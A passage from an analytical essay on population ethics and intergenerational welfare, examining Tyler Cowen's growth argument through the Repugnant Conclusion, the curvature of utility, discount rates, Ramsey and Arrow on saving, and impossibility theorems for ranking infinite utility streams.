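- Total welfare counts for something.
- No value, however large it becomes, can outweigh all the others by itself.
- No value stops mattering, so a large enough addition to it always makes a real difference.

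A society with little culture or dignity can keep raising its overall score by adding people whose lives are barely worth living. If the score has no ceiling, it eventually exceeds that of every society with plenty of culture and dignity, which breaks the third condition. If the ceiling is, say, 100 points, then once the score reaches 99.9, no number of extra people can add more than 0.1, which breaks the fourth. Cowen compared the result with Arrow's theorem, because a single value can still determine how societies are ranked even when comparing welfare between people prevents any one person's preferences from doing so.

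He thought the fourth condition was the easiest to give up, but if welfare has a ceiling, discovering enough people on other planets would make the lives of everyone on Earth count for almost nothing. A ceiling on the value of new lives would also not apply when nobody new is born. In Cowen's Paradox of the Chairs, a windfall can either give twenty million people fantastically happy lives or make everybody's chair slightly more comfortable. With enough people, the chairs produce more total welfare. Much of the growth in a comfortable society may consist of similarly small improvements, which is one reason Cowen needs values besides welfare.

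In *Resolving The Repugnant Conclusion*, Cowen (2001) tried to avoid that conclusion by fixing in advance the largest population anyone may consider. In one example, he compared fifty billion people with welfare of 800 to forty trillion with welfare of 0.3. The totals are 40 trillion and 12 trillion, so the smaller population ranks higher. The larger one would rank higher only if each of its lives were worth more than 1. For any fixed maximum, the value of a barely worthwhile life can be set low enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. To justify such a low value, Cowen argued that we judge one life partly by imagining billions like it. Parents expect each child to stay special however many they have, whereas a single mediocre hot dog seems less valuable when we imagine a world full of them.

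This adjusts the evidence to fit the verdict. If someone adds a population of 400 trillion to the list, a muzak-and-potatoes life must be worth less than 0.1, although nothing about the life has changed. Cowen admitted he had "no knockdown argument" for the intuition.

In a 2022 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, *The most controversial claim in Stubborn Attachments*, Tyler Cowen wrote that moral comparisons are possible only within the "cone" of an episode of sustainable growth, and that his framework cannot resolve the Repugnant Conclusion "or many issues of scale". This position drops the first of his four conditions, a move he had called "a surrender, not a solution" in 1996.

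Giving up on the comparison is reasonable for 100 trillion people living on potatoes, since no government will ever face that choice. Zuber and colleagues (2021), a group of 29 philosophers and economists, go further, arguing that a theory need not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion to be acceptable. But the two societies in the table are ordinary growth paths that start from the same point, so restricting comparisons to the cone does not exclude them. Real countries also differ in how much of their growth has come from adding people and how much from raising incomes.

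### How much growth in welfare comes from population?

Between 1960 and 2019, consumption per person rose sixfold in Japan and threefold in Mexico, while the population grew by about 30 per cent in Japan and tripled in Mexico. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils, Jones and Klenow, 2025) compares such countries on the total view. Jones and Klenow's earlier measure of welfare left population out.

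They start from total welfare in a given year, W = N·u(c), where N is population and u(c) is the welfare of a person who consumes c. A 1 per cent rise in population raises W by 1 per cent. A 1 per cent rise in consumption raises it by less, because extra consumption adds less and less to welfare. Expressed as the growth in consumption that would do equal good, the growth of welfare is

v(c)·g_N + g_c,

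where g_N and g_c are the growth rates of population and of consumption per person. The weight v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption.

Adhami and colleagues estimate this weight from the extra wages Americans demand to accept a slightly higher risk of death. They use a US government estimate, based on such evidence, of $7.4 million for the value of a life in 2006. Spread over the 40 years a middle-aged American could still expect to live, this is $185,000 a year, or 4.87 times consumption per person, which was $38,000. For other countries and years, they assume welfare is a constant plus the logarithm of consumption, which gives poorer countries lower weights.

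| Average yearly growth, 1960–2019 | Consumption per person | Population | Weight on population | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1.8% | 2.1% | 3.4 | 8.6% |
| United States | 2.2% | 1.0% | 4.4 | 6.5% |
| China | 3.8% | 1.3% | 1.8 | 5.8% |
| Japan | 3.2% | 0.5% | 3.8 | 4.9% |
| Germany | 2.9% | 0.2% | 4.0 | 3.7% |

Across 101 countries, welfare grew by an average of 6.2 per cent a year and consumption per person by 2.1 per cent, so population growth accounts for two-thirds of the growth in welfare. If larger countries count for more, the share is about half. When countries are ranked by welfare growth instead of consumption growth, Mexico rises from the 36th percentile to the 88th, and Germany falls to the 11th. For the world since 1500, consumption per person rose 20-fold, while welfare measured in consumption units rose about 3,700-fold.

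With a weight near 5, an extra 0.2 points of population growth is worth as much as one point of growth in consumption per person. A modest difference in birth rates or immigration could therefore cancel a one-point lead, which Cowen would consider enormous if it lasted.

The results depend heavily on the size of the weight. If a year of life is worth just one year's consumption, welfare grows at almost the same rate in Mexico (3.8 per cent a year) and Japan (3.7). With half the original value of an American life, the figures are 4.8 and 4.0. Results for poor countries are much less stable. If the value of extra consumption falls more slowly than the logarithm implies, Ethiopia's welfare grows by 30.4 per cent a year instead of 4.4, which over 59 years is equivalent to multiplying consumption by about 60 million. Halving the value of an American life while keeping the logarithm implies that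 life in 67 of the 101 countries was not worth living in 1960. Adhami and colleagues sensibly changed the formula to avoid this, but this makes the figures depend partly on their own judgement about poor people's lives.

Even a perfect estimate of what people pay for safety would not show what it is worth to be born. Adhami and colleagues assume that someone who wants about 5 per cent more consumption to accept a 1 per cent shorter life would want the same to accept a 1 per cent chance of never having existed. But someone who never exists loses nothing, and wage data come only from people who already have a life to lose. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, found that measures of this sort are fragile even for people who already exist. Using the rise in the value that Americans put on their lives, they estimated that lifetime welfare has increased more than fivefold since 1940,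 but that it has fallen by more than half if the correct interest rate is four percentage points higher than the one they used.

Adhami and colleagues do not argue that the total view is right or that governments should raise birth rates. Their calculation uses past changes in population and consumption, and does not estimate how one affects the other.

### Can one life replace another?

All three scoring formulas treat people as replaceable. If someone dies and somebody else with the same welfare takes their place, no score changes. Cowen partly accepts this. In a passage of the book that Callard criticises, he recalls a job interview in 1986 at which he could not say why we should not value lives at replacement cost. Nobody should spend $1 million repairing a house that would cost $500,000 to rebuild, and he thinks a weaker version of this reasoning applies to spending $4 million to save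 a life when a new one costs $10,000. He says the new life makes up for some of the loss "at least in utility terms".

Callard replies that a person cannot be replaced the way a house can. A new child, she writes, "in no sense at all substitutes for a recently dead loved one". Cowen also argues that losing a civilisation is worse if no new one ever follows, so replaceability must matter. Callard answers that the second civilisation can be good without replacing the first. She is right, and her point also applies to the total view, since someone can welcome a birth without thinking that it cancels a death.

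Cowen answered in Cato Unbound that lives "are either commensurable or they are not". He argued that if they are, sustainable growth gives "a decisive answer", and that otherwise nobody can rank social outcomes meaningfully.

Treating lives as commensurable does not settle how to rank societies, since the total and average views both do so yet rank the two societies in the table in opposite ways. And if lives cannot be traded against each other, the Pareto principle still ranks outcomes in which the same people all do better. Cowen's *Stubborn Attachments* describes a middle position, the Principle of Roughness. Someone who judges Mozart and Beethoven roughly equal need not prefer Beethoven after discovering one more short piano piece by him, though a large enough discovery would settle the matter. If lives are comparable in this rough way, we need not rank societies that differ slightly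 in size. But the principle does not help with Mexico and Japan, where the differences are large and point in opposite directions.

Cowen concluded in *Two Ways to Value Human Life* (2019) that societies value lives both to allocate money and to advertise their belief in human dignity, which he called "PR for the society as a whole". Callard objected that this advertising is false if old people's remaining lives are worth less, as Cowen's argument for spending less on them assumes.

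She also offers an alternative, which she calls bounded obligations. She will read and discuss a student's one-page outline but will not read drafts. She owes each student that much and no more, and sets this limit without deciding whose mind is worth most. A health service could likewise ask how much care it owes each person.

Suppose a health service decides that it owes every patient up to £100,000 of treatment. If 1,000 patients each need that much and the budget is £60 million, it can choose 600 of them by lottery, without judging anyone's life to be worth less. So Cowen is wrong that policy is impossible unless we put values on lives. But the service still has to decide whether to raise the budget to £100 million or spend the extra £40 million on schools. Callard's refusal to read drafts also depends partly on how much time they take, and we can't set a limit based on time or money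 without some view of what else we could do with it.

Bounded obligations also give little guidance about growth. If each generation owes the next a decent start, two paths that both provide one are equally acceptable, even if one is three times as rich. Population size does not matter either, because nobody has a claim to be born. For the same reason, people who would exist only on the faster path cannot demand that anyone choose it. The displaced weaver, who exists on both paths, can still demand retraining or a pension, however rich those later people would be.

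## Does a lasting growth advantage outweigh any early sacrifice?

Cowen's argument adds up gains and losses across generations until two societies have moved far apart, so the later gains must be large enough to win the sum. Whether they are depends on two numbers. The curvature of utility, η, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer, and δ is the yearly rate at which one counts welfare for less only because it comes later. Economists often write the yearly welfare of someone who consumes c as

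u(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η),

or as ln c when η is 1. With this formula, an extra pound does twice as much good for one person as for another who is twice as rich if η is 1, four times as much if η is 2, and eight times as much if η is 3.

### Two growth paths

Path A starts with consumption of 1 and grows at 1 per cent a year, while path B starts at 0.5 and grows at 2 per cent. The people on B give up half their consumption so that it will grow one percentage point faster for ever. For simplicity, both paths have the same number of people every year, everyone consumes the average, and δ is zero. B's consumption catches up with A's after 69 years, whatever η is.

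If η is 1, B's yearly welfare minus A's is ln 0.5 + 0.01t. This starts at −0.69, reaches zero after 69 years and keeps rising. After 139 years, B's gains have made up for its early losses, and its lead in total welfare then grows without limit.

If η is 2, yearly welfare is −1/c. It is negative because welfare now has a ceiling, set here at zero, that no amount of consumption can reach. A negative value is a person's distance below that ceiling and does not mean that their life is bad. A's shortfall starts at 1 and shrinks by 1 per cent a year, so over an endless future it adds up to 1/0.01, or 100. B's starts at 2 and shrinks by 2 per cent a year, which adds up to 2/0.02, also 100. The paths tie, although B's cumulative welfare is below A's at every date and equals it only in the limit.

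If η is 3, A wins, even though people on B are 74 times richer than people on A after 500 years.

| η | Total welfare on path A | Total welfare on path B | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit, and faster | B |
| 2 | −100 | −100 | Tie |
| 3 | −25 | −50 | A |

Each doubling of consumption adds 2^(1−η) times as much welfare as the doubling before it. At η = 1 every doubling adds the same amount, so welfare can grow without limit. At η = 2 each doubling adds half as much as the last, so the total gain, ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, never exceeds 1.

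The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let path A grow at rate g_A, and let path B start with a fraction s of A's consumption and grow at the faster rate g_B. When η is above 1, A's shortfalls add up to 1/[(η−1)²g_A], and B's add up to s^(1−η)/[(η−1)²g_B]. B is therefore better only if

s > (g_A/g_B)^(1/(η−1)).

The right-hand side is above zero for every η greater than 1, so some early sacrifices are too large for faster growth to make up. If η is 1 or less, welfare has no ceiling, and B's yearly lead in welfare eventually exceeds any fixed amount, however low B started. A lasting growth advantage between two growing societies therefore outweighs every finite sacrifice only if η is at most 1.

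If A doesn't grow at all, its yearly shortfall never shrinks and its total shortfall is infinite, so B ranks higher whatever η is. Cowen's argument is therefore much stronger against permanent stagnation than against slower growth. The boundary at η = 1 is also sharp only in theory. With η at 1.1, the formula ranks B above A unless B's people start by giving up more than 99.9 per cent of their consumption. Someone used to $60,000 a year would have to live on less than $60, and would starve well before their consumption fell that low.

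### What is the value of η?

In the literature survey *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves points out that η measures three things in the standard model. These are how much people dislike risk, how much worse inequality among people alive at the same time makes an outcome, and how much worse inequality between generations makes it. Economists have estimated η from the first two because people make choices about risk and redistribution every day.

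One way to estimate η uses Okun's leaky bucket. Suppose a government moves money from someone with £50,000 to someone with £20,000 and loses some on the way. A person who would accept the transfer until the loss reaches 40 per cent has an η of about 0.55. A limit of 60 per cent implies an η of 1, and a limit of 80 per cent implies about 1.75.

Income taxes provide another estimate, assuming that governments try to make every taxpayer give up the same amount of welfare. If η = 1, this means taxing everyone at the same percentage, so a system that takes a larger share from the rich implies a higher η. Greaves reports estimates of 1.97 from British taxes in 1973–4 and 1.3 to 1.4 from those in the late 1990s. Studies of how much insurance people buy suggest values from 2 to 4. In surveys that asked people to make hypothetical choices on behalf of their grandchildren, the median η was 2 to 3 for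 risk and about 2 for inequality.

Most of these estimates are above 1, which counts against the claim that a growth gap outweighs any sacrifice, but they leave open how large a sacrifice it can outweigh. At η = 1.3, B is better than A unless its people initially give up more than 90 per cent of their consumption, while at η = 4 the limit is 21 per cent. It is also doubtful that one value of η suits all three purposes. People may dislike inequality among their contemporaries because it causes envy or shuts the poor out of social life, and neither can happen between people who live centuries apart. An η estimated from taxes may therefore be too high for comparing growth paths.

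### Does more income keep making people happier?

Surveys of happiness offer a more direct test. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin noticed that richer Americans reported being happier than poorer ones, yet average happiness in the United States had not risen with average income since the 1940s. He suggested that people judge their incomes against those of others around them. If relative income were all that mattered, paths A and B would be equally good in every year, because the average person on either path always has the average income. Growth would not improve welfare, and B's first generations would be no worse off if they all halved their consumption together.

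Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, compared many more countries and found that people in richer ones are more satisfied with their lives. Each doubling of income went with a similar rise in satisfaction, and they saw no income at which the rise stopped. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' satisfaction with life kept rising with income, but their day-to-day mood stopped improving above about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth used a phone app to ask about 33,000 working Americans how they felt at random moments, and in 2021 reported that mood kept rising with the logarithm of income well beyond that point. When Killingsworth and Kahneman reviewed the evidence together in 2023, they found that mood levelled off only among roughly the least happy fifth of people.

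If survey answers measured welfare exactly, a constant rise with each doubling of income would mean that η is 1. *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Richard Layard and colleagues, 2008) estimated 1.26 from surveys in more than 50 countries. At that value, B beats A unless B's people initially give up more than 93 per cent of their consumption. But richer people also tend to have better health and steadier jobs, so comparisons between people may overstate the effect of money itself. Answers on a scale from 0 to 10 also cannot keep rising forever.

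The meaning of survey answers may also change. Cowen, in the Conversations with Tyler interview, thinks comparisons between countries understate the benefits of wealth because people use words differently. Kenyans report being fairly happy with their health care, and he doubts that this is because the care is unusually good. He adds that surveys leave out everyone who died because a medicine did not exist yet or because they had to take a dangerous job. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik (2025), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, make a similar argument about changes over time. They estimated how far people's standards had shifted, using old American surveys that asked people to rate both their past and present lives. After the correction, American well-being rose along with GDP from the 1950s to the early 2000s. Shifting standards would explain Easterlin's flat line, provided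 that people remember their earlier lives accurately.

Cowen concedes that utilitarians have only modest reasons to want wealth beyond comfort, and he is right if η is well above 1. At η = 2, raising a person's yearly income from $30,000 to $60,000 adds as much to their welfare as all possible growth beyond $60,000. At η = 3, all that later growth adds only a third as much. If η is 1, however, going from $60,000 to $120,000 is worth as much as going from $30,000 to $60,000, and the utilitarian's reasons are strong. Cowen's concession is therefore hard to combine with the claim that, counting welfare alone, a lasting growth gap outweighs any sacrifice. He doesn't need to combine them, because he also values discovery and art, but he would then need to show that those values have no upper limit.

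### What a growth gap is worth when the future counts for less

Even if η is 1, a growth gap has only a limited value once δ is above zero. A path that starts at c₀ and grows at rate g then has total welfare of

(ln c₀)/δ + g/δ².

Raising consumption in every year by a fraction λ adds ln(1+λ)/δ to this total, and raising the growth rate by Δg adds Δg/δ². The two are equally good when

λ = e^(Δg/δ) − 1.

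With δ at 1 per cent, a permanent extra percentage point of growth is as good as an immediate and permanent rise of 172 per cent in consumption. The equivalent rise is 40 per cent with δ at 3 per cent and 22 per cent with δ at 5 per cent, and it grows without limit as δ approaches zero. Path B, whose people halve their consumption to gain that point of growth, is better than path A only if δ is below about 1.4 per cent.

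The percentage λ is the same measure that Robert Lucas applied to recessions. Lucas, in *Macroeconomic Priorities*, his 2003 address to the American Economic Association, imagined a person whose consumption follows a rising trend but goes above and below it at random, and asked how much more consumption would make up for the fluctuations. The answer is approximately

λ = ½ησ²,

where σ is the typical size of the fluctuations. It was 3.2 per cent in American data for 1947 to 2001. With η = 1, removing every fluctuation would be worth one-twentieth of 1 per cent of consumption, and even with η = 4 it would be worth only a fifth of 1 per cent. In earlier work, Lucas had estimated that another percentage point of growth was worth about 20 per cent of consumption, which is close to what the formula gives for δ = 5 per cent. By these figures, one point of growth is worth about 400 times as much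 as an end to business cycles, even with heavy discounting.

This calculation assumes that everyone shares equally in recessions, but some people lose their jobs and most don't. Lucas discusses models that allow for this and still thinks better stabilisation policy could not be worth more than a tenth of 1 per cent. A larger difficulty is that few known policies would raise growth by a point for ever. The reforms Lucas recommends would raise the level of consumption but not its long-run growth rate. By his account, abolishing American taxes on income from capital would eventually raise consumption by 7.5 to 15 per cent, but people would first have to consume less while they invested more, which reduces the overall gain to 2 to 4 per cent. If δ is 3 per cent and η is 1, raising growth permanently by a tenth of a point would be worth about the same.

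The next table combines the two numbers to show the largest initial cut in consumption that people could accept, in return for growth of 2 per cent a year instead of 1 per cent, without lowering the total.

| η | δ = 0 | δ = 1% | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | 63% | 28% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 44% | 23% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 3 | 29% | 23% | 15% |

When δ is 3 per cent, extra growth is worth a substantial but limited sacrifice, and the choice of η makes little difference to its size, but when δ is zero, the size of the justified sacrifice depends almost entirely on η.

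### The Ramsey formula

Anyone who sets δ to zero still has to give later consumption less weight if people will be richer. An extra pound in year t adds e^(−δt)c(t)^(−η) to total welfare. If consumption grows at rate g, the value of that pound falls each year at the rate

r = δ + ηg.

Economists call this the Ramsey formula after Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician whose work on saving led to it. Suppose δ is zero, η is 2, and incomes grow at 2 per cent. A pound a century from now is worth only 1.8 pence today, because people will be more than seven times as rich and will need it less. With growth of 1 per cent, the same pound would be worth 13.5 pence, so faster growth lowers the value of saving for later generations.

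Greaves lists the values that several economists, including Nicholas Stern, William Nordhaus and Martin Weitzman, used in the debate over how much to spend on preventing climate change. The last column of the table follows from their figures.

| | δ | η | g | r | Value today of £100 in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern (2007) | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | £25 |
| Nordhaus (2008) | 1% | 2 | 2% | 5% | 67p |
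| Weitzman (2007) | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | 25p |

Only a quarter of the difference between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates comes from δ. The rest comes from Nordhaus's higher η and his more optimistic growth forecast.

The formula applies only to small changes along a path whose growth is already known, so using it to compare whole paths can cause large errors. With η = 2, if we valued all of B's extra consumption after 500 years at the rate for one extra pound on path A, we would overstate the welfare gain by a factor of about 74, because the first extra pounds are worth far more than the last. A cost-benefit study makes this mistake if it discounts the extra income from a permanently higher growth rate as if it were the income from a new bridge.

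### The case for counting all generations equally

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) assumed that δ is zero. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. Roy Harrod later described it as "rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion". They reasoned that curing a headache does the same good whether the sufferer lives in this century or the next. However, Ramsey also told friends at Cambridge that he did not worry about the eventual cooling of the world, because its present value at compound interest was almost nothing.

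In the interview with Wiblin, Cowen imagined astronauts who travel at nearly the speed of light and return in the distant future, having aged only a little. It would be absurd to care less about their safety because their ship was faster. In an argument that Greaves credits to a 1992 paper by Cowen, a woman named Sarah could live either in this century or, slightly better off, in the next, and nobody else would be affected. The Pareto principle implies that it is better for Sarah to live later, but a δ above zero may imply that it is worse.

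If discounting applied backwards as well as forwards, past deaths would be worse than present ones. If it applies only forwards, people can foresee that they will regret their choices. In an example from Greaves, Ben discounts his future pleasure by 60 per cent a day but counts past pleasure in full. On Monday he prefers one doughnut on Tuesday to two on Wednesday, because he values the one at 0.4 and the two at 0.32. By Wednesday both days count equally, and he wishes he had chosen two. A society that discounts future welfare in this way will later wish it had invested more.

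Discounting future welfare may look more reasonable than it is because people confuse it with discounting money. Money invested today earns interest, so a dollar now can become more than a dollar next year. This argument, which Cowen discusses in *Caring about the Distant Future*, gives a firm good reason to discount its profits. It also gives us reason to invest wisely on behalf of later people, but it doesn't make their pain or pleasure matter less. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit considered other common defences of discounting, including that we may be less sure about distant effects and that later people may be richer. He argued that we should allow for these facts directly, since neither changes by a fixed percentage every year.

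Discounting people's welfare by birth date also ranks people alive today in odd ways. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) considers a δ of 3 per cent a year with 25 years between generations. The lifetime welfare of a person of 50 or more then counts for about twice as much as that of their children, and four times as much as that of their grandchildren. Few people who accept this δ for long-term policy would accept that ranking when deciding whom a hospital should treat.

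Lower discounting affects today's generations too. Eden (2023), in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, shows that under standard assumptions "caring more about the future means caring less about the elderly". Suppose the market interest rate is 4 per cent and 30-year-olds save as they please, so that each values £1 at the age of 70 at 20p now. Suppose the government respects those choices but discounts the consumption of later generations at only 3 per cent. It then values £1 for someone who will be 30 in 40 years' time at 30p now. When that year comes, £1 for a 70-year-old will count for as much as 67p for a 30-year-old. If the government had used 4 per cent for both, £1 would have counted equally for the old and the young. Cowen's wish to spend less on the old therefore fits his view of discounting, although someone could reject both by denying that people's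 own saving shows how much their old age matters.

### How much saving can one generation owe?

The best-known objection to setting δ at zero is that it demands too much of the people who live first, and Ramsey's own results support it. He supposed that welfare has a maximum, which he called Bliss, and that a community should save enough to reach or approach it. Saving a pound less this year lets people enjoy spending that pound but slightly delays the approach to Bliss. Ramsey balanced these two effects to get his rule that the amount saved, multiplied by the value of an extra pound of consumption, should equal the present shortfall from Bliss. In his illustration, a family has £500 a year, and Bliss is 8 units of welfare. If the family spends £200, it enjoys 3 units, so its shortfall is 5. An extra pound of spending is then worth about a sixtieth of a unit, and £300 × 1/60 is 5, so the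 family should save £300. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, turned this into a case for discounting, drawing on Koopmans. Suppose that only the first generation can invest, and that each unit it gives up provides every later generation with a small extra amount for ever. If δ is zero, the endless small gains outweigh any loss short of ruin, so however much the first generation invests, it ought to invest more. Arrow also considered the case in which later generations can invest too. If savings earn a constant return α, a community that saves a fraction σ of its income grows at the rate σα. With δ at zero, the Ramsey formula becomes α = ησα, so the community should save a fraction 1/η of its income. Arrow cited estimates of η of 1.5 or less, which imply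 saving at least two-thirds of income, and called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

The claim that a growth gap outweighs every sacrifice requires η to be at most 1, and when η is 1 the rule is to save 100 per cent. Saving 99 per cent is better than saving 98, and 99.9 is better still, but saving everything leaves nothing to live on, so there is no best plan. The assumptions behind the claim therefore also imply that each generation should live on as little as it can, which is awkward for the claim's supporters.

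Arrow concluded that δ should be about 1 per cent. The best rate of saving is (α−δ)/(ηα), so if α is 5 per cent and η is 1.5, raising δ from zero to 1 per cent lowers the best rate only from 67 to 53 per cent, still far more than most people would call reasonable. Greaves describes two alternatives that keep δ at zero. Some economists infer that η must be higher than Arrow supposed, and at η = 4 people should save 25 per cent. Others point out that new technology raises later incomes without anyone saving, which makes sacrifices by earlier and poorer people less worthwhile. Both alternatives avoid extreme saving and reduce how much early sacrifice a growth gap can justify.

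Cowen's answer is more practical. He thinks the best way to help the distant future is to build good institutions and norms, work hard, save and be loyal to family and friends, and that this would produce more growth than extreme material sacrifice. He may well be right that half-starved people invent little. But this is a claim about what causes growth, and if extreme saving did produce faster growth, his argument would still recommend it within the limits that rights set. He also says that nobody needs to believe δ is exactly zero, as long as a much better future has "decisive weight" in present choices. A low positive δ is enough for most purposes, since at δ = 1 per cent and η = 1, a one-point growth gap is worth a 63 per cent cut in consumption.

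Population growth makes the demands larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* notes that Ramsey took future numbers of people as given. Koopmans, in the 1960s collection *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, let population grow and tested ethical principles by their implications. He found that he could treat generations equally if he compared welfare per head. If he counted every person instead, it was always better to postpone the benefits of a sacrifice, since more people would be there to enjoy them later. With population growing at 1 per cent a year, a benefit of fixed size per person does 2.7 times as much good if everyone waits a century, and waiting another century would multiply the good by 2.7 again. Koopmans concluded that anyone who weights welfare by population has to discount. People who hold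 the total view, which welcomes extra lives, therefore have more reason than others to set δ above zero.

Rawls, who feared that heavy saving would impoverish the first generation, objected to adding up welfare across generations at all. He saw that discounting would reduce the sacrifices, but he did not think it had moral merit in itself. His principle for ranking institutions within a generation looks at how the worst-off fare. Applied across generations, it would always favor path A, where nobody ever has less than 1, over path B, where the first generation has 0.5. It would also forbid the first generation in a poor society to save anything, so everyone after them would stay poor.

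Rawls therefore proposed a separate principle of just saving. People who do not know which generation they belong to decide how much a generation should save at each stage of development, assuming earlier generations followed the same rule. Poor generations save little and richer ones more, until society is wealthy enough to sustain just institutions. After that, nobody has a duty to make later people richer, which explains Rawls's sympathy for Mill's economy without growth. A rich society choosing between paths A and B would do nothing wrong by taking A, whatever the value of η, while a society too poor to maintain courts and schools would have a duty to grow. The principle limits what anyone can demand of the first generation, but Rawls gave no formula for the saving rates, so it rarely settles a close case.

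### Special duties to people nearby

Perhaps a generation may favour itself and its immediate successors, just as parents may spend more on their own children than on strangers. Arrow thought so, and imagined each generation giving its own welfare full weight and all later generations a smaller but equal weight. In a survey he cites, people valued lives saved in 100 years only slightly more than lives saved in 200, which fits this pattern. With a constant δ of 1 per cent, they would have valued the earlier lives 2.7 times as much.

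The generation alive in 2100 will also favour itself. We would like it to treat the people of 2200 as its equals, but it will save less than we would wish, and we have to allow for this when deciding how much to leave it. Arrow describes the result as a game between generations. When η is constant, society follows roughly the path it would have followed if everyone had discounted at some constant rate, even though nobody thinks that people in 2200 matter less than people in 2100. Ramsey saw the same conflict in 1928, and allowed only a constant rate in his calculations because any other would lead successive generations to disagree.

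Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, defends discounting on similar grounds. He thinks philosophers who favour a δ of zero may have overlooked reasons for action that depend on our relationship to the people affected. Cowen and Parfit and several later philosophers instead distinguish what is good from what people must do. As Greaves reports, they argue that future welfare can be just as valuable as ours even if we have no duty to maximise the total. This seems the clearer way to put it. A father who saves his own child instead of two strangers may be acting rightly without believing that the outcome is better. Similarly, special duties could justify refusing to halve our consumption for the sake of path B, even though someone outside both societies could still judge B better.

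### What economists recommend

Since the arguments leave δ and η open, some researchers have asked specialists for their views. In 2001 Martin Weitzman used the consumption discount rates named by 2,160 economists. He treated the spread of answers as uncertainty about the true rate and averaged the weights that the rates imply for future consumption. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent. The average weight is the same as with a certain rate of 1.7 per cent over 100 years and 1.2 per cent over 300 years, because the 5 per cent rate adds less and less to the average. In the very long run, the equivalent rate approaches the lowest plausible one. Christian Gollier showed in 2004 that averaging future values instead of present ones gives the opposite result, a rate that rises towards the highest plausible one. Greaves argues that the puzzle arises because neither average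 follows from maximising expected welfare.

In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman and colleagues surveyed about 200 economists who had published on discounting, asking for a separate value for each part of the Ramsey formula. The most common answer for δ was zero, the median was 0.5 per cent and the mean was 1.1 per cent. For η, the median was 1 and the mean was 1.35. With the median values, a society could cut its initial consumption by up to 86 per cent in exchange for growth of 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, so path B is clearly better than path A. With the mean values, the limit is 46 per cent, so halving consumption is slightly too much and path A is better.

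## Can paths be ranked over an endless future without favouring the present?

With δ at zero and η at 1, path B ranked above path A because its total welfare grew faster. But both totals were infinite, so neither was larger than the other, and the ranking needs a rule to support it.

Stopping the count at a fixed date does not solve the problem, because the choice of date can determine which path ranks higher. At η = 1, A is ahead if the count stops after 100 years, but B is ahead if it stops after 200. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Ramsey adds that anyone who stops at some date must still decide how much wealth to leave for the people alive afterwards, which requires valuing their lives.

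Sometimes no path is best. The same article describes an example, which it credits to David Gale, in which endless generations must share a cake that never spoils. If an extra slice does more good for someone who has little, making any unequal division more equal would improve it. But the only perfectly equal division gives every generation nothing. Adding up welfare doesn't identify a best path either, because consumption must fall towards zero on every path. If a life with no consumption counts as +1, every total is infinite, and if it counts as −1, every total is minus infinity.

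Ramsey avoided infinite totals by adding up each year's shortfall from Bliss. This method requires welfare to have a ceiling and paths to approach it quickly, so it works for A and B at η = 2 but not at η = 1.

### What equal treatment rules out

People who refuse to discount want a ranking that treats generations alike and also satisfies the Pareto principle. With endless generations, these aims conflict if treating generations alike means that every reshuffle of their welfare levels leaves an outcome equally good. Suppose infinitely many generations have good lives and infinitely many have bad ones. If one generation's lives go from bad to good, there are still infinitely many generations of each kind, so some reshuffle turns the new outcome back into the old one. The two outcomes would then be equally good, but by the Pareto principle the new one is better. Economists therefore usually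 require only finite anonymity, under which rearranging the welfare levels of finitely many generations leaves an outcome equally good.

Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, proved that even the weaker condition of finite anonymity is incompatible with the Pareto principle if the ranking must be complete and continuous. A continuous ranking never jumps after tiny changes in welfare.

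A continuous ranking of endless paths cannot satisfy both finite anonymity and the Pareto principle. Suppose the first generation has welfare of 0, and eleven later generations have 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Raising each of the ten later generations below 1 by 0.1 produces the same list of welfare levels as raising only the first generation from 0 to 1, so finite anonymity makes the two changes equally good. If the later levels are 0.01 apart, a hundred gains of 0.01 are as good as raising the first generation from 0 to 1. An endless path can contain such sequences with arbitrarily small gaps, so arbitrarily small gains can match the first generation's gain of 1. If the ranking is continuous, making no change must then be as good as that gain, which contradicts the Pareto principle.

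Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no social welfare function, a formula that gives each path a number, can meet the other conditions, even if the ranking is allowed to jump. This holds even if each generation's life can only be good (1) or bad (0).

1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order, and pair each generation with one fraction. For any number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the path on which the generations with fractions below r have good lives and the rest have bad ones.
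2. Let z(r) be the same path with one more generation raised to a good life. By the Pareto principle z(r) scores higher than x(r), so there is a gap between their two scores.
3. Now take a larger number, s. Infinitely many fractions lie between r and s, so infinitely many generations have good lives on x(s) and bad ones on x(r). At most one generation, the extra one on z(r), can do worse on x(s) than on z(r).
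4. On z(r), swap that generation's welfare with that of a generation whose fraction lies between r and s. By finite anonymity the score stays the same. After the swap nobody does worse on x(s) and infinitely many do better, so x(s) scores higher than z(r).
5. The gap for r therefore lies entirely below the gap for s. Every number between 0 and 1 has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap.

Each gap must contain a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as there are numbers between 0 and 1. There are fewer, because one can list all the fractions but not all the numbers between 0 and 1.

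### Rankings that exist but that nobody can write down

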